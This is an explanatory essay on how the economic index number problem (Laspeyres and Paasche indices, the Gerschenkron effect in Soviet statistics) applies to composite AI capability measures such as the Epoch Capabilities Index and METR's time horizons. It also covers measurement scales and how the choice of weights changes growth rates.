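# The index number problem in economics and the measurement of AI capability growth

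## The index number problem and composite AI capability indices

The index number problem is the difficulty of using a single number to describe the change in many unlike things, such as a country's prices or output. Several sensible rules give different answers from the same data. The problem predates modern statistics. In 1707, an Oxford student stood to lose his fellowship under a fifteenth-century income limit of five pounds. William Fleetwood collected old prices and averaged their changes to show how much the value of five pounds had changed over 260 years. Economists have since proposed more than a hundred index formulas.

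Organisations that test AI models such as GPT-5 or Claude face a similar problem. Models improve at coding, mathematics and science at different speeds, so measuring how fast AI capability as a whole is growing requires combining these speeds. The usual method is a composite capability index, which gives each model one score computed from its results on many tests. Economists have worked on the problem for much longer, so their version comes first.

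### A country with two goods

An imaginary country makes only bread and computers. In the first year it sells 10,000 loaves at 4 dollars each and 10 computers at 1,000 dollars each. In the second year it sells 10,200 loaves at 4.20 dollars each and 15 computers at 800 dollars each. Bread output grew by 2 per cent and computer output by 50 per cent. How much did total output grow?

One could count objects, which rise 2.0 per cent, from 10,010 in the first year to 10,215 in the second. One could average the two growth rates and get 26 per cent. Or one could weight each growth rate by the good's share of the country's spending in the first year, 80 per cent for bread and 20 per cent for computers, and get 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6 per cent.

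All three calculations are arithmetically correct. The count is silly because it treats a computer as equal to a loaf. The simple average depends on how the statistician divides goods into categories. If the statistician lists white bread and brown bread as two goods, each growing at 2 per cent, the average drops from 26 to 18 per cent even though the same goods were produced. The third rule avoids this problem because splitting bread in two also splits its spending share, but it still relies on a decision to let buyers' spending determine how much each good matters. A statement that "output grew by x per cent" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the rule used.

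The price of a good is what a buyer pays for one unit of it, and the quantity is the number of units. Value is price times quantity, which in the first year of the example is 40,000 dollars for bread and 10,000 for computers. A good's spending share is its value divided by the total, so 0.8 for bread and 0.2 for computers. Its growth factor is the later quantity divided by the earlier one, so 1.02 for bread and 1.5 for computers. An index number, or index, is a single number that summarises the change in many unlike things between two dates or places. A quantity index summarises changes in the quantities of goods, with prices or values as weights; in the example, it is 0.8 × 1.02 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.116. A price index summarises changes in prices, with quantities or spending shares as weights.

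The two kinds of index fit together. Total spending in the example went from 50,000 to 54,840 dollars, a factor of 1.0968. Part of that change comes from quantities and part from prices, and the way to separate them is to change one at a time. At first-year prices, the second year's goods would have cost 55,800 dollars, so quantities account for a factor of 55,800 / 50,000 = 1.116. Now keep the second year's goods and let prices move: the bill goes from 55,800 to 54,840, a factor of 0.983. Multiply the two factors and the 55,800 cancels, which leaves the 1.0968 again. With p for prices, q for quantities, 0 and 1 for the two years and Σ for a sum over all goods:

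Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₀ = (Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀) × (Σp₁q₁ / Σp₀q₁)

In words, the change in value equals a quantity index times a matching price index. "Matching" matters: the quantity index here uses first-year prices, so the price index has to use second-year quantities, or nothing cancels. (Starting from second-year prices would split the same total differently, which is where the Laspeyres and Paasche indices of the next section come in.)

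Total spending is a sum of receipts, so it is comparatively easy to observe. A statistician who also has a good price index can use the identity to get the quantity index by division. The identity also means that anyone who proposes a quantity index is making a claim about prices, which others can check.

### Benchmarks and why they wear out

Measures of AI capability are built from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified consists of coding tasks. Keeping the tasks fixed lets testers compare scores from different years, but it also puts a ceiling on the score. Once the best models get nearly every task right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, which is called saturation.

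Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. They expect, for example, that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both get close to full marks on the older benchmark WinoGrande, although o3 is the stronger model. A benchmark can also fail to separate weak models. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, dropped the scientific reasoning test GPQA Diamond from its index because it had saturated. A long series therefore has to combine several benchmarks. The section on chained indices covers how to replace an old benchmark with a new one.

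### Three ways to build one number

The most direct way to build a composite index is to take a weighted average of scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company computes its Intelligence Index, now in version 5.0.1. The index groups nine tests into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and a general category), each worth 25 per cent. In the coding category, FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change the code of open-source projects, counts for 15 per cent of the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which they carry out tasks at a computer's command line, counts for 10 per cent. Four tests have a weight of 15 per cent each and together make up 60 per cent of the index.

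Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of model profiles, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in the general category. The plain average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0. If Artificial Analysis had given knowledge work a weight of 40 per cent and the other three categories 20 per cent each, the total would have been 29.0. With the 40 per cent on science instead, it would have been 23.4. The equal weights are the company's choice, much like the equal weights in the simple average of bread and computers.

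How to scale the scores is a second, less visible decision. AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, produces an Elo rating, which is calculated by comparing competitors in pairs, as in chess. To average this rating with percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 1,000 becomes a score of 0.25. A different divisor would stretch or shrink the gaps between models on this test, which would have the same effect on the index as changing the test's weight.

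The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes another route. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, computes it by assuming that each model has one underlying capability and each benchmark one difficulty, and by looking for the values that best explain all the scores. In mid-2026 the index drew on 41 benchmarks. The equation, from Ho and colleagues' paper, is

score = σ(α(C − D))

The score is a model's result on a benchmark, between 0 and 1. C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope. A high α means that the tasks are of similar difficulty, so scores rise steeply over a small range of capability. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is the link function, the assumed curve that converts a benchmark score into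 a distance between capability and difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent. With α = 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty should get 88 per cent, a model 4 units above 98 per cent and a model 6 units above 99.8 per cent. The score saturates because the first 2 units of capability add 38 percentage points, while the last 2 add about 1.5, or one task on a 66-task test.

The equation allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose (again with slopes of 1) that model X scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and 5 per cent on a hard one. Inverting the curve shows that the hard benchmark is 2.9 units above the easy one. Model Y was tested only on the easy benchmark and scored 88 per cent, so it is 2.0 units above X. Model Z was tested only on the hard one and scored 50 per cent, so it is 2.9 units above X and 0.9 above Y. Ho and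 colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all the possible pairs. They estimated C, D and α by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, and added a mild penalty on extreme values.

The data cannot fix the scale. Adding 10 to every C and every D leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every C and D while halving every α, so someone has to choose a zero point and a unit. The paper sets WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it includes only models with at least four benchmark results. The section on units discusses what a point on this scale means. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a newer estimation method than the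 paper's, with better-justified uncertainty estimates.

Ho and colleagues assume that each model has a single capability. They say this is false but defend it as the simplest thing to try. The predictions fit fairly well, accounting on average for 81 per cent of the variation in actual scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But the errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude models tend to do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

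Nobody sets weights by hand in the ECI, but the choice of benchmarks seems to weight the index implicitly. In the least-squares version, every score enters the fit, so a domain with ten benchmarks affects the result more than a domain with two, which is a milder form of the white-bread-and-brown-bread trick.

The third method is to find a common unit, and METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, uses human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it uses expert estimates instead. It then runs the AI model on over a hundred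 tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve for the chance of success against the human time. The time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes. The 50 per cent rate applies across tasks of that length rather than to each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

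Minutes are a real unit with a zero, which is a large advantage over a score of 26 or 150. But the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A common unit does not settle how much coding should count against medicine or law. The ceiling problem also remains. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, and METR (2026) calls even the enlarged set nearly saturated. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

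### How the two problems correspond

With both sides in view, the analogy looks like this.

| Economic statistics | AI capability | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Good (bread, computers) | Domain (coding, mathematics) | Usable |
| Quantity (loaves, machines) | Measured ability in a domain | Weak: no natural unit |
| Price | Weight of a domain in the index | Weak: no market sets it |
| Basket of goods | Benchmark suite | Usable |

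The problem is in the two middle rows. Fifteen computers are one and a half times as many as ten, but it is far from clear that a benchmark score of 60 per cent reflects one and a half times the ability behind a score of 40 per cent. Prices come from what buyers pay, and nobody sells mathematics ability or coding ability by the unit.

Because of these two gaps, AI measurement has no value identity. A national statistician can multiply a price index by a quantity index and compare the product with observed spending. The maker of a capability index has no observed total to check against, so a bad choice of weights can stay in the index for years without producing a contradiction.

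### Why people want a yearly rate

A steady yearly rate in index points can be used for forecasting, but the forecast can still be very loose in human terms. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score of about 2.65 puts the best models at around 4.4 by October 2028. Capability on this scale correlates well with METR's time horizon, so they translated the forecast into task length and got 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than ten times the bottom, and the forecast is far beyond the 16 hours up to which METR trusts its measurements.

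People also use growth rates to compare periods. Epoch AI estimated that the ECI grew about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after it, but warned that estimates for before 2023 are very uncertain.

The most important use of a composite index is probably detecting acceleration, because AI systems that speed up AI research might first show up as a bend in the index's curve. METR investigated acceleration at Anthropic. Zvi's commentary on the findings, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI), relays an estimate that progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. By his account, the result relies on unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once and its rate otherwise stayed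 the same.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through intermediate steps before they answer). The frontier is the best score that any model had reached by a given date. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units a year equals about 13 ECI points, using the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to convert between the scales. The two estimates agree well, though they share much of their data.

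The figure of 14 points a year may already be too low. It is based on models up to the summer of 2026, the highest of which was Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, above the trend for reasoning models before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 would reach only about 167 by then. One model 7 points above the line does not establish a new rate, especially since the 90 per cent interval for a single frontier model is about 6 points wide, but that uncertainty alone would not easily explain the gap.

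## Laspeyres and Paasche: how the choice of basket changes the growth rate

A quantity index uses prices as weights, but prices change along with quantities, so anyone who compares two years has to decide which year's prices to use. The Laspeyres index uses the prices of the earlier year and the Paasche index uses those of the later year. In the notation of the previous section:

Laspeyres quantity index = Σp₀q₁ / Σp₀q₀

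Paasche quantity index = Σp₁q₁ / Σp₁q₀

Both formulas divide the cost of the later year's goods by the cost of the earlier year's goods, and they differ only in which prices they use to calculate those costs.

### Two growth rates from one set of goods

The difference between Laspeyres and Paasche is easy to see in the country that makes only bread and computers if computer prices fall steeply. This example uses new numbers, kept small to simplify the arithmetic.

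| | Quantity, first year | Quantity, second year | Price, first year | Price, second year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 10 | 40 | $10 | $2.50 |
| Bread | 100 | 110 | $3 | $3 |

At first-year prices, the first year's goods cost 10 × 10 + 100 × 3 = 400 dollars and the second year's goods cost 40 × 10 + 110 × 3 = 730 dollars. The Laspeyres index is 730 / 400 = 1.825, or growth of 82.5 per cent. At second-year prices, the first year's goods cost 10 × 2.50 + 100 × 3 = 325 dollars and the second year's goods cost 40 × 2.50 + 110 × 3 = 430 dollars. The Paasche index is 430 / 325 = 1.323, or growth of 32.3 per cent.

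The gap comes from the computers. The country made 30 more of them, which adds 300 dollars to output at the old price and 75 dollars at the new one. The ten extra loaves add 30 dollars either way. Computer output grew fastest while computers became cheaper, so the old prices give that growth more weight. If computers had stayed at 10 dollars, both indices would show growth of 82.5 per cent. If their price had doubled to 20 dollars, the Paasche index would show the higher growth, at 126 per cent.

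A formula gives the size of the gap for any number of goods. Let L be the Laspeyres quantity index and P the Laspeyres price index, Σp₁q₀ / Σp₀q₀, which is 325 / 400 = 0.8125 here. Let cov be the covariance between the goods' price factors and their growth factors, weighted by first-year spending shares. It is negative when the fast growers tend to be the goods whose prices fell relative to the rest. Then

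Paasche / Laspeyres = 1 + cov / (P × L)

In the example, cov is −0.408 and P × L is 1.483, so the ratio is 0.725, and 0.725 × 1.825 gives back 1.323. When growth and price changes are unrelated, cov is zero and the two indices agree, even if some goods grew much faster than others.

Spending shares can hide all this because they may hardly change. Computers took 25 per cent of spending in the first year and 23 per cent in the second. The Laspeyres index is the average of the growth factors, weighted by first-year shares: 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1.1 = 1.825. The same average with second-year shares gives growth of 77 per cent, whereas the Paasche index gives 32 per cent. The second-year share of computers already includes the fourfold rise in their number, so multiplying it by four counts the rise twice. The Paasche index is instead the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) of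 the growth factors, weighted by second-year shares: 1 / (0.233/4 + 0.767/1.1) = 1.323. This matters for AI because the data on how people use it usually come as shares.

There is no formal reason to prefer one index to the other. Diewert (2026), in *On the Theory and Practice of Proper Indexes*, calls them "equally important", and both fail the time reversal test, which he describes. Suppose that in a third year the country returns to exactly the first year's prices and quantities. A Laspeyres index for the return trip uses second-year prices and gives 325 / 430 = 0.756. Multiplying the two steps gives 1.825 × 0.756 = 1.38, so output seems to have grown by 38 per cent although it is the same as in the first year. Two Paasche steps give an apparent loss of 27.5 per cent. The usual remedy is the Fisher index, the geometric mean of the two, which a later section covers.

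### Gerschenkron and Soviet machinery

The best-known case of such a gap comes from the Soviet Union's first Five-Year Plans. Soviet statisticians valued output at the "unchanged prices of 1926/27" and calculated that machinery production rose elevenfold between 1927/28 and 1937. Western economists thought this too high, but Harrison (2000) recounts in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955* that the leading experts did not think the statisticians were lying. They looked for something in the statisticians' method that would exaggerate growth without anyone intending it.

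One of them was Alexander Gerschenkron, an economist who had studied the Soviet economy at the Federal Reserve before moving to Harvard in 1948. In *A dollar index of Soviet machinery output, 1927-28 to 1937*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Gerschenkron (1951) valued Soviet machines at 1939 American prices instead of rouble prices. According to the figures that Harrison collected, output measured this way was 5.25 times as high in 1937 as in 1927/28, which is growth of roughly 20 per cent a year, against roughly 30 per cent in the official series. Gerschenkron and Nimitz (1952) later used the same method for oil products in *A dollar index of Soviet petroleum output, 1927-28 to 1937*.

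Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, takes the machinery study to have shown that the official growth rates were high because of unsuitable technique, not false data, since a Laspeyres index with 1926/27 weights overstated real expansion. The American prices came from an economy that already mass-produced tractors and lorries, so they probably resembled late Soviet prices more than early ones. Still, comparing 5.25 with 11 does not isolate the effect of late versus early weights, because Gerschenkron's series leaves out military machinery and the official one includes it. Machines that did not exist in 1926/27 were also a problem for the official series, which generally valued them at the prices of their first months of production.

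Hodgman (1953), in *Soviet Machinery Output*, found an apparent error in the study's companion index of value added (output minus bought-in materials). Gerschenkron meant to count value added in farm machinery as 53 per cent of gross output in every year, but in his totals the share drops to 27 per cent by 1937. Hodgman calculated that this index should have reached 488 in 1937 instead of 445 (1927/28 = 100).

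Economists now use the term "Gerschenkron effect" for the gap between early-weighted and late-weighted growth. Gerschenkron demonstrated it directly on American data, by calculating the growth of United States machinery output from 1899 to 1939 once at 1899 prices and once at 1939 prices. For the Soviet Union, the direct comparisons came from economists who published about ten years after him. Harrison's figures show how many times the output of 1927/28 the country produced in 1937:

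| Estimate | At early prices | At late prices |
|---|---|---|
| Moorsteen, civilian machinery | 17.9 (1928 prices) | 8.9 (1937 prices) |
| Nutter, civilian machinery | 11.4 (1928 prices) | 3.9 (1955 prices) |
| Bergson, national product | 2.75 (1928 costs) | 1.62 (1937 costs) |

Ofer, in the encyclopedia entry *Index Number Relativity*, gives slightly different values for Bergson's estimate, 2.65 and 1.54. These values still imply growth of 11.4 per cent a year at early prices and 4.9 per cent at late prices. Depending on which prices are used, the same economy had either an extraordinary boom or a fast but not unheard-of expansion.

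Tractors and motor vehicles were the equivalent of the computers. According to Harrison, who draws on Moorsteen's data, their prices fell by more than half between 1928 and 1937, while their share of the value of machinery output rose from 1 to 37 per cent. Ofer attributes the fall to mass production, which made heavy goods cheaper relative to farm produce and the products of light industry.

The effect requires such a large change in relative prices, and it can disappear afterwards. The choice of weights changed Moorsteen's measure of growth in machinery output by a factor of three up to 1937, but it made little difference between 1937 and 1955. Dividing his output figures for 1955 by those for 1937 gives growth of 3.4 times at 1928 prices, 3.5 times at 1937 prices and 3.3 times at 1955 prices.

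Harrison argues against assuming that the lowest estimate is the most trustworthy. The geometric mean of Moorsteen's early-weighted and late-weighted figures for 1937 is 12.6, while the official figure, once corrected for small workshops missing from the base year, is 10.2. So the official growth rate may have been too low in machinery, where Gerschenkron had looked for exaggeration, although Harrison does find large exaggeration for industry as a whole up to 1955. Nutter's figures are lower than Moorsteen's partly because he used fewer, broader product groups and so missed much of the improvement within each group.

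Even specialists can mistake one index for the other. Naum Jasny, another of the early critics, divided the value of Soviet output by a price index with fixed 1926/27 weights and described the result as output at 1926/27 prices. But by the value identity of the previous section, dividing value by a Laspeyres price index gives a Paasche quantity index. As Harrison points out, Jasny's figures were late-weighted, which made his growth rates look low next to other economists'.

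### Fenoaltea's objection

Fenoaltea (2019), in *Of economics and statistics*, denies that the Gerschenkron effect is an index number problem. He rejects the view, common in the literature, that the early-weighted index is biased upwards and the late-weighted one downwards, with the truth between them. He imagines a small industry that catches 100 beavers worth 2 dollars each and another that catches 200 deer worth 1 dollar each. Then the beaver hunters learn to imitate the animal's mating call. They catch 200 beavers with the same labour, and the price of a beaver drops to 1 dollar. The combined output of the two industries grows by half at early prices and by a third at late prices. But together they still earn 400 dollars and employ the same number of people, and prices in the rest of the economy have not changed. Fenoaltea concludes that their real output has not grown, so both indices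 overstate its growth. Both would understate it if productivity had doubled in the economy at large but had not changed in deer hunting.

He measures an industry's product by what it will buy in other goods or in labour. Applied to bread and computers (again with stable prices elsewhere), this gives growth of 7.5 per cent, the rise in total spending from 400 to 430 dollars. This is a reasonable measure of an industry's size but a poor measure of how much more people can do with its products, because someone who wanted beavers can now have twice as many for the same money. For AI, the question is usually how much more people can do. A company that doubles the number of tasks its model can do and halves the price of each has the same revenue as before, but few people would say that the model's capability had not grown.

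Fenoaltea gives a clear real example from Italian engineering between 1871 and 1911. The industry consisted of making new machines, which grew 10.4-fold, and maintenance, which was still done by hand and grew 1.6-fold. New machines made up 45 per cent of the industry's 1871 output at 1871 prices but only 18.5 per cent at 1911 prices. Total output therefore grew 5.56-fold at 1871 prices and 3.23-fold at 1911 prices, or about 4.4 and 3.0 per cent a year.

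### Cowen's consumption basket for AI

In July 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen applied this idea to AI in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*. He notes that many AI tests deliberately use hard problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. He supports such tests but thinks they distort estimates of progress, because most people ask AI for fairly easy things, such as standard legal advice, help with homework, a travel plan, a change to a recipe or someone to talk to. In his view these requests are the real consumption basket of AI, and an index of progress could weight each use by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would pay for it.

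Cowen expects such an index to show "staggeringly high" progress since late 2022, much higher than many other tests suggest, because models have become far better and more reliable at everyday tasks, whatever their failings at Olympiad problems. He expects it to show much less future progress than people anticipate, because many answers are already too good to improve much. For example, a more powerful model can add little to legal advice that is already correct.

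He also notes that baskets change and that, as in economics, earlier and later weights can give different rates of progress. Researchers could estimate how people will use AI in five years and measure progress with those weights, though he calls this more speculative. If everyday uses stay much the same, he expects the gap between his measure and the hard tests to widen, because performance on everyday uses will approach its maximum while new hard problems keep appearing.

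### A test with counted tasks

Benchmark scores work poorly as quantities, as the previous section noted, but completed tasks can be counted. Suppose testers keep a fixed set of 1,000 everyday requests and 100 research projects that would each take a specialist several weeks. They count a task as done if a professional in the field would accept the result without changes, and this standard stays the same. The best models at three dates get the following invented results.

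| | Three years ago | Today | In three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests done, of 1,000 | 200 | 950 | 980 |
| Research projects done, of 100 | 4 | 6 | 40 |

The weights are what an average user would pay for one completed task. Today they are 1 dollar for an everyday request and 2 dollars for a research project, because most users don't need research projects. In three years, when many more of the users are laboratories and engineering firms, the weights are 1 dollar and 20 dollars. With today's weights, the total rises from 200 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 208 to 962 and then to 1,060. With the future weights, it rises from 280 to 1,070 and then to 1,780.

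| Weights | Growth over the last three years | Growth over the next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Today's uses | 363% | 10% |
| Future uses | 282% | 66% |
| Research projects only | 50% | 567% |

Both of Cowen's predictions come true here. Measured by today's uses, past progress is much faster, and future progress much slower, than on a test of research projects alone. The slowdown is close to inevitable, because a perfect model completing all 1,100 tasks would score 1,200 with today's weights, only 25 per cent above the present 962. With the future weights it would score 3,000, almost three times the present value.

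For the next three years, the index with today's weights is a Laspeyres index and the one with future weights is a Paasche index. Neither answer is wrong. A travel agency that will go on asking for travel plans should expect very little from the next three years of AI progress, and 10 per cent is a fair summary of what it will get. A drug company that plans to hand research projects to AI as soon as it can should use weights closer to the future ones. The disagreement between them is about what they want done, and no better test of the models would remove it. (Looking back from today, the same present-day weights belong to the later date, so the 363 per cent is a Paasche figure. In the same way, Moorsteen's 1937 prices are late weights for the years before 1937 and early weights for the years after.)

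Late weights give the higher growth rate here, the reverse of the Soviet case, because the fast-growing research projects gain value per unit, whereas the fast-growing Soviet goods lost it. That gain in value is an assumption, and it could easily be wrong. If AI makes research projects plentiful, the price of one more might fall, as it did with tractors. Swapping the two sets of weights, so that a project is worth 20 dollars today and 2 dollars in three years, also swaps the results. Today's weights then give 66 per cent growth for the next three years, and the future weights give 10 per cent. Cowen's slowdown therefore depends on users placing little value on hard tasks now.

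The way people use AI today is weak evidence for that. A model that completes 6 research projects out of 100 will get few requests for them, however valuable a finished one would be. Time spent measures what people ask for, which depends partly on what the models can already do. Willingness to pay, which Cowen prefers, is a better measure, but only if someone also asks about tasks that the models still fail. Tractors and vehicles made up 1 per cent of Soviet machinery output in 1928, which would have been a bad guide to how much the country wanted them.

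Data on time spent also carry a risk of double counting, because they come as shares. At the last date in the example, with the future weights, research projects account for 45 per cent of the total value. Averaging the growth factors of the two domains with these later shares gives growth of 256 per cent over the next three years, while the Paasche index gives 66 per cent. The error is the same as in the bread-and-computers example, but it is worse here because the two domains grow at such different speeds.

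Cowen's claim about the past is also sensitive to the starting count. If the models of three years ago had completed one research project instead of four, the hard test would show growth of 500 per cent, faster than the everyday index, even though 94 of the 100 projects would still be out of reach. Progress on hard tests looks slow when measured as the share of problems solved, but can look very fast when measured as a ratio to a tiny starting count. Cowen describes hard tests as ones on which AI still fails most of the core problems, which fits the first measure.

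The slowdown in everyday uses depends in turn on counting successes rather than failures. Between today and the last date, completed requests rise from 950 to 980 (3 per cent), while failures fall from 50 to 20 (60 per cent). The fall in failures changes little for someone who checks every answer, but the number of failures may determine whether a firm that wants to stop checking can use the system at all. Measured by failures, everyday AI would still be improving quickly.

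## Units of measurement: what benchmark scores lack that quantities have

Completed tasks can be counted, just as loaves of bread can, but people usually read a benchmark score as a measure of ability, and as a measure of ability it does little more than rank models. The LessWrong post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 problems. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but the scores don't show how much better.

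### Three types of scale

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the places in a race. The winner beat the runner-up, but the gap could be a second or an hour. On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity, but the zero is arbitrary. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as kilograms, minutes and loaves do, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

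The types of scale differ in how much one can change the numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows a new zero and a new unit, which turns x into ax + b with a positive a. A ratio scale allows only a new unit, which turns x into ax. A claim about growth is meaningful if it stays true under every change the scale allows.

| Scale | Example | Ranking | Points per year | Acceleration | Per cent per year |
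|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Places in a race | Yes | No | No | No |
| Interval | Degrees Celsius | Yes | Yes, in a stated unit | Yes | No |
| Ratio | Kilograms, minutes | Yes | Yes, in a stated unit | Yes | Yes |

Acceleration can be measured on an interval scale because it compares two gains. If a quantity goes from x₀ to x₁ to x₂, the second gain divided by the first is (x₂ − x₁) / (x₁ − x₀). Replacing each x with ax + b leaves this fraction unchanged, since b drops out of the differences and a cancels. The percentage growth from x₀ to x₁ becomes a(x₁ − x₀) / (ax₀ + b), which still contains b, so it depends on the choice of zero.

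Even on a ratio scale, whether something is accelerating can depend on whether its growth is measured as a percentage or an absolute amount. A quantity that goes from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years grows at a steady 100 per cent a year, but its yearly gain doubles each time. People who argue about exponential growth in AI often have different measures in mind.

### Loaves, kilograms and the commensurability test

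Economists rarely worry about the units of goods, because changing the unit changes the price in proportion. In the bread-and-computers example of the previous section, the country baked 100 loaves at 3 dollars each in the first year and 110 loaves in the second. If a loaf weighs half a kilogram, it baked 50 kilograms at 6 dollars per kilogram and then 55 kilograms. Switching to kilograms halves the quantity and doubles the price, so the first year's bread is worth 300 dollars either way. The Laspeyres quantity index is 730 / 400 = 1.825 in both units.

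The commensurability test requires that an index not depend on the units in which statisticians count the goods. The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices all pass it, but some simple formulas fail. One such formula divides the average price in the second year by the average price in the first. Suppose bread stays at 3 a loaf, or 6 a kilogram, while the price of another good falls from 10 to 2.50. Pricing bread by the loaf gives (2.50 + 3) / (10 + 3) = 0.42, a fall of 58 per cent. Pricing it by the kilogram gives (2.50 + 6) / (10 + 6) = 0.53, a fall of 47 per cent.

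When a shop doubles the amount of bread in each unit it sells, it charges twice as much per unit, so the price adjusts automatically. Benchmark scores lack this automatic adjustment. If Artificial Analysis halved the divisor it applies to its office-project ratings, someone would have to halve the test's weight as well.

Prices would not correct a quantity counted from the wrong zero, but goods have an obvious zero. If bread output rose from 100 loaves to 110, a statistician who counted only the loaves above the first 50 would record a rise from 50 to 60, or 20 per cent instead of 10. The error would soon show, because 50 loaves at 3 dollars each would not add up to what people spent on bread. An AI index has neither an obvious zero nor a spending total that would reveal a wrong one.

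### Three growth rates from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. In the original fit by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On the rescaled ECI, they score 125.8 and 150. (The data behind one of Epoch AI's charts give GPT-4 125.7, because refitting shifts past values slightly.) In METR's table of January 2026, their time horizons are 3.5 and 214 minutes. The earlier figure for GPT-5 was 137 minutes, based on an older set of tasks.

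| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw fitted capability | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.05 units | 66% |
| ECI | 125.8 | 150 | 24.2 points | 19% |
| METR's time horizon | 3.5 min | 214 min | 210.5 min | about 61 times |

The 66 and the 19 per cent describe the same estimates on two scales. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI set at 130 and 150 points, have raw values of 1.81 and 2.65, so 0.84 raw units became 20 points, and the conversion is roughly

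ECI = 86.9 + 23.8 × raw capability

This puts GPT-4 at 125.0, close to the published value. WinoGrande's difficulty, which is the zero point of the raw scale, is about 87 on the ECI scale. An ECI of zero corresponds to a raw capability of about −3.65, and there is no reason to think that ability begins there.

Epoch AI could have produced almost any other percentage by choosing a different origin for its scale. Subtracting 100 from every score would put GPT-4 at 25.8 and GPT-5 at 50, a rise of 94 per cent, while adding 1,000 would cut the rise to 2 per cent. Neither change would affect any predicted benchmark score. Multiplying every score by ten would change the unit, which would increase the difference from 24.2 to 242 points but leave the growth at 19 per cent. The percentage therefore depends on the origin and the number of points depends on the unit, and the data do not determine which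 origin or unit to use.

Gaps between scores can still be compared with each other. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps". o1-mini is 0.53 of a jump above GPT-4 on the raw scale and 0.46 on the ECI, with slightly different data. Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year equals a little under 0.6 of a jump a year.

The time horizon looks like a much more dramatic story, but most of the drama comes from a change of scale. Ho and colleagues convert raw capability C into METR's horizon with a formula that fits fairly well (its R² is 0.85):

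time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

Substituting C values of 1.60 and 2.65 gives horizons of 3.8 and 181 minutes, a factor of 48. Because the function is exponential, adding a fixed amount to C multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. A gain of 0.19 raw units, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon. Epoch AI gives a rounder figure of 5 points per doubling, as of the index's launch. The 19 per cent figure and the 61-fold rise thus mostly describe the same development, but only the second is measured on a scale with a true zero.

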